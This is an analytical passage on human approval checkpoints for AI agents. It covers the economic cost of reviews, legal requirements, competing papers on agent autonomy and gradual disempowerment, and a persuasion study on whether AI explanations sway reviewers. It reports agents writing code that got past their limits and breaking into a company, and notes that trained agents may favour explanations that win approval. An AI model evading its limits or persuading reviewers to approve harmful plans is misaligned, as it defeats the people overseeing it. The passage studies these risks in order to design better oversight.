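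The comparison deliberately favours agents by assuming that developers have solved the safety problems, that the transition is smooth, and that agents can replace people perfectly in any job. Sytsma presents the results as an upper bound on the economic gains. Even so, safety benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP would be enough to justify keeping AI as a tool, depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 years.

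Suppose an AI catastrophe would do as much harm as losing 100 years of GDP, a number invented for illustration. Given the range for the period up to 2045, a ban on agents would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by at least 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. People who agree about the economics may therefore still disagree about the ban, because they disagree about whether the risk is anywhere near that large.

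Tool World is close to Karnofsky's original proposal, but it is a poor guide to how much a checkpoint for serious actions only would slow work. A company whose agents do most of their work freely and ask before the few irreversible steps keeps most of the speed. However, one of Sytsma's results is evidence against widespread approval. The large gains appear mainly in simulations where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, and they are small where the share is below 25%. If people had to approve every step of every experiment, the number of people available would limit research again. The simulations with many agents also tend to have cheaper and more productive ones, so the share of agents isn't the only cause of the faster growth.

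### Prevention, delay or a new label

A legal requirement changes a firm's choice, because the firm can't simply drop the check when it stops being profitable. The requirement can have three different effects.

An approval requirement prevents unapproved actions if someone other than the person or program trying to act has to enforce it. European payment codes work this way because the bank must refuse to pay without a code, though they don't protect a payer who has been deceived.

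Other requirements mainly delay the transfer of power. Utah's agreement already sets out when doctors' prior approval of each renewal may end. OpenAI resumed training after each pause. Delay can be useful if people spend the time finding flaws or collecting evidence, but it also postpones any economic gains. Sytsma estimates that each year sooner that agents can start to replicate themselves would be worth about 60% of current GDP, again assuming that the agents are safe.

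A requirement only relabels the transfer of power if the machine's decisions go ahead as before, with a person's name on them. The model shows how this happens. A law that demands a human review makes the firm pay r, but it doesn't ensure any particular catch rate. The cheapest way to comply is then to shorten the review. At $60 an hour, the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each refusal would cost two cents. (Doctors earn more than that, but the point is the same.)

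To tell these effects apart, a regulator could compare outcomes with and without the requirement. If as many harmful actions go through as before, the requirement has probably added approval in name only. The regulator could also plant harmful requests and directly measure what share reviewers catch. The fraud-rate limits in European payment law come closest to this kind of test.

A legal requirement can also reduce the competitive pressure that Gwern described, because no firm it covers can get ahead of the others by dropping its checks. Firms the law doesn't cover can still gain that advantage, which is why a requirement works better for payments within Europe than for weapons.

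### Where to draw the line

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should develop AI systems that can write and run new code beyond any limits set in advance, because that freedom could let a system override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some of that control. Fully autonomous systems are the highest of the five levels they describe. At the lowest level, a program simply prints the model's output. At the levels in between, the model chooses between set paths, picks which tool to use, or decides whether to continue with another step.

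Their evidence comes from existing research, product descriptions and news reports, and they don't measure how much harm each level causes. The levels also track autonomy better than danger. An agent that can only call a payment tool is below the top level but could still empty an account, while one that writes its own code in a well-sealed sandbox might do no harm at all. The July attack is nonetheless close to what they feared. OpenAI's agents had limits, but wrote and ran code that got past them. (All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which the agents broke into 17 months later.)

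*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, is more a forecast than a prohibition. In the future they consider most typical, people and organisations keep control of AI, and controlling it makes up a growing share of people's work. They want policy to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. McKinsey estimates that the people who oversee the bank's agent already cost more than its tokens, which fits part of this forecast. But McKinsey also advises firms to reduce that work, and many users of coding agents have already done so. The forecast could still hold, because people can control an agent through its budget, its permissions or an off switch without approving each command. It would look much weaker if people also lost those controls.

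*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen gradually, as ordinary incentives erode human influence over the main systems of society until the result is an existential catastrophe. The argument doesn't depend on a hostile AI or a single technical breakthrough. Under the cost model, every firm could be right to drop its own check, and people could still end up with little influence over the economy. Approval of individual actions can't prevent this. A clerk can refuse a loan, but nobody asks the clerk to approve the gradual replacement of the lending department. The paper therefore calls for more research, international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes in society.

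*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this type, pointing out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The pressure on checkpoints also depends on that progress. If agents stopped getting faster and more reliable, waiting for a person would stop becoming a greater disadvantage, and firms would have less new reason to drop their checks. OpenAI's interruptions in 2026 lasted days or weeks, too short to make much difference.

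Anthropic argued that requiring people to approve every action wouldn't necessarily make them safer, and its later experiment on coding commands fits that argument. The argument is weaker against requiring approval only for irreversible actions, since only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's February 2026 study appeared to be irreversible.

Both Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues might accept an agent that works freely within fixed limits and asks before crossing them. They would probably disagree about an agent whose limits a user can lift with one click, since Anthropic offers that option and Mitchell and colleagues think the risk grows with each step of control a user gives up.

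### When the reviewer can't follow the plan

In the cost model, the catch rate depends only on the reviewer, but in reality it also depends on how hard the plan is to judge. Suppose a future agent makes errors ten times less often than the agent in the first example, but handles jobs where each error costs 100 times as much. Its plans are so complicated that the reviewer catches only 2% of the harmful ones. Each review now saves $2.00, slightly more than the original $1.70, so the firm would keep the reviews even though they prevent very little of the harm. The expected harm that gets past the reviewer has risen from $8.30 to $98.00 per action.

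The agent's explanation may not help. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held almost 19,000 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders, without being told which. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

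The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for doing well. They moved opinions 8.3 points compared with the unrelated chat, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the humans did. In a separate experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

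The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It normally wrote replies of about 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Accuracy mattered much less, with accurate and inaccurate claims about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (correlation 0.05). This is the most worrying result for approvals, because a reviewer who relies on the agent's account has to notice when part of it is wrong.

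The study didn't test approvals, and it differs from them in some reassuring ways. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, whereas an agent that asks to delete old records usually has no such instruction. Training that rewards finished tasks might still favour explanations that win approval, however. A reviewer can also count the rows a command would delete, while there is no quick way to test a view on a policy. The participants had at most £1 at stake, and an engineer responsible for a live database has more to lose and might be harder to convince.

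Other differences are less reassuring. An approval takes effect at once, so it doesn't help that the effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, or that the effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. A reviewer with thirty seconds has less time to be persuaded, but also less time to check the claims. The experiment in which analysts chose Claude Code's favoured option 86% of the time is closer to real agent work, and it also suggests that an AI can sway the person deciding.

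The limit on length suggests capping how much an agent may write in support of its request. This would probably reduce the agent's influence but not eliminate it, since the length-limited AI was still about as persuasive as a coached debater. Claude Code's automated reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations at all. A human reviewer often needs some explanation, so it would be safer to give her facts from another source, such as a trial run on a copy of the database.

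When nobody can judge a plan by reading it, a small test may still show whether to approve it, as with Yudkowsky's protein. If even a small test could do serious harm, the reviewer has to refuse the plan or approve it on trust.
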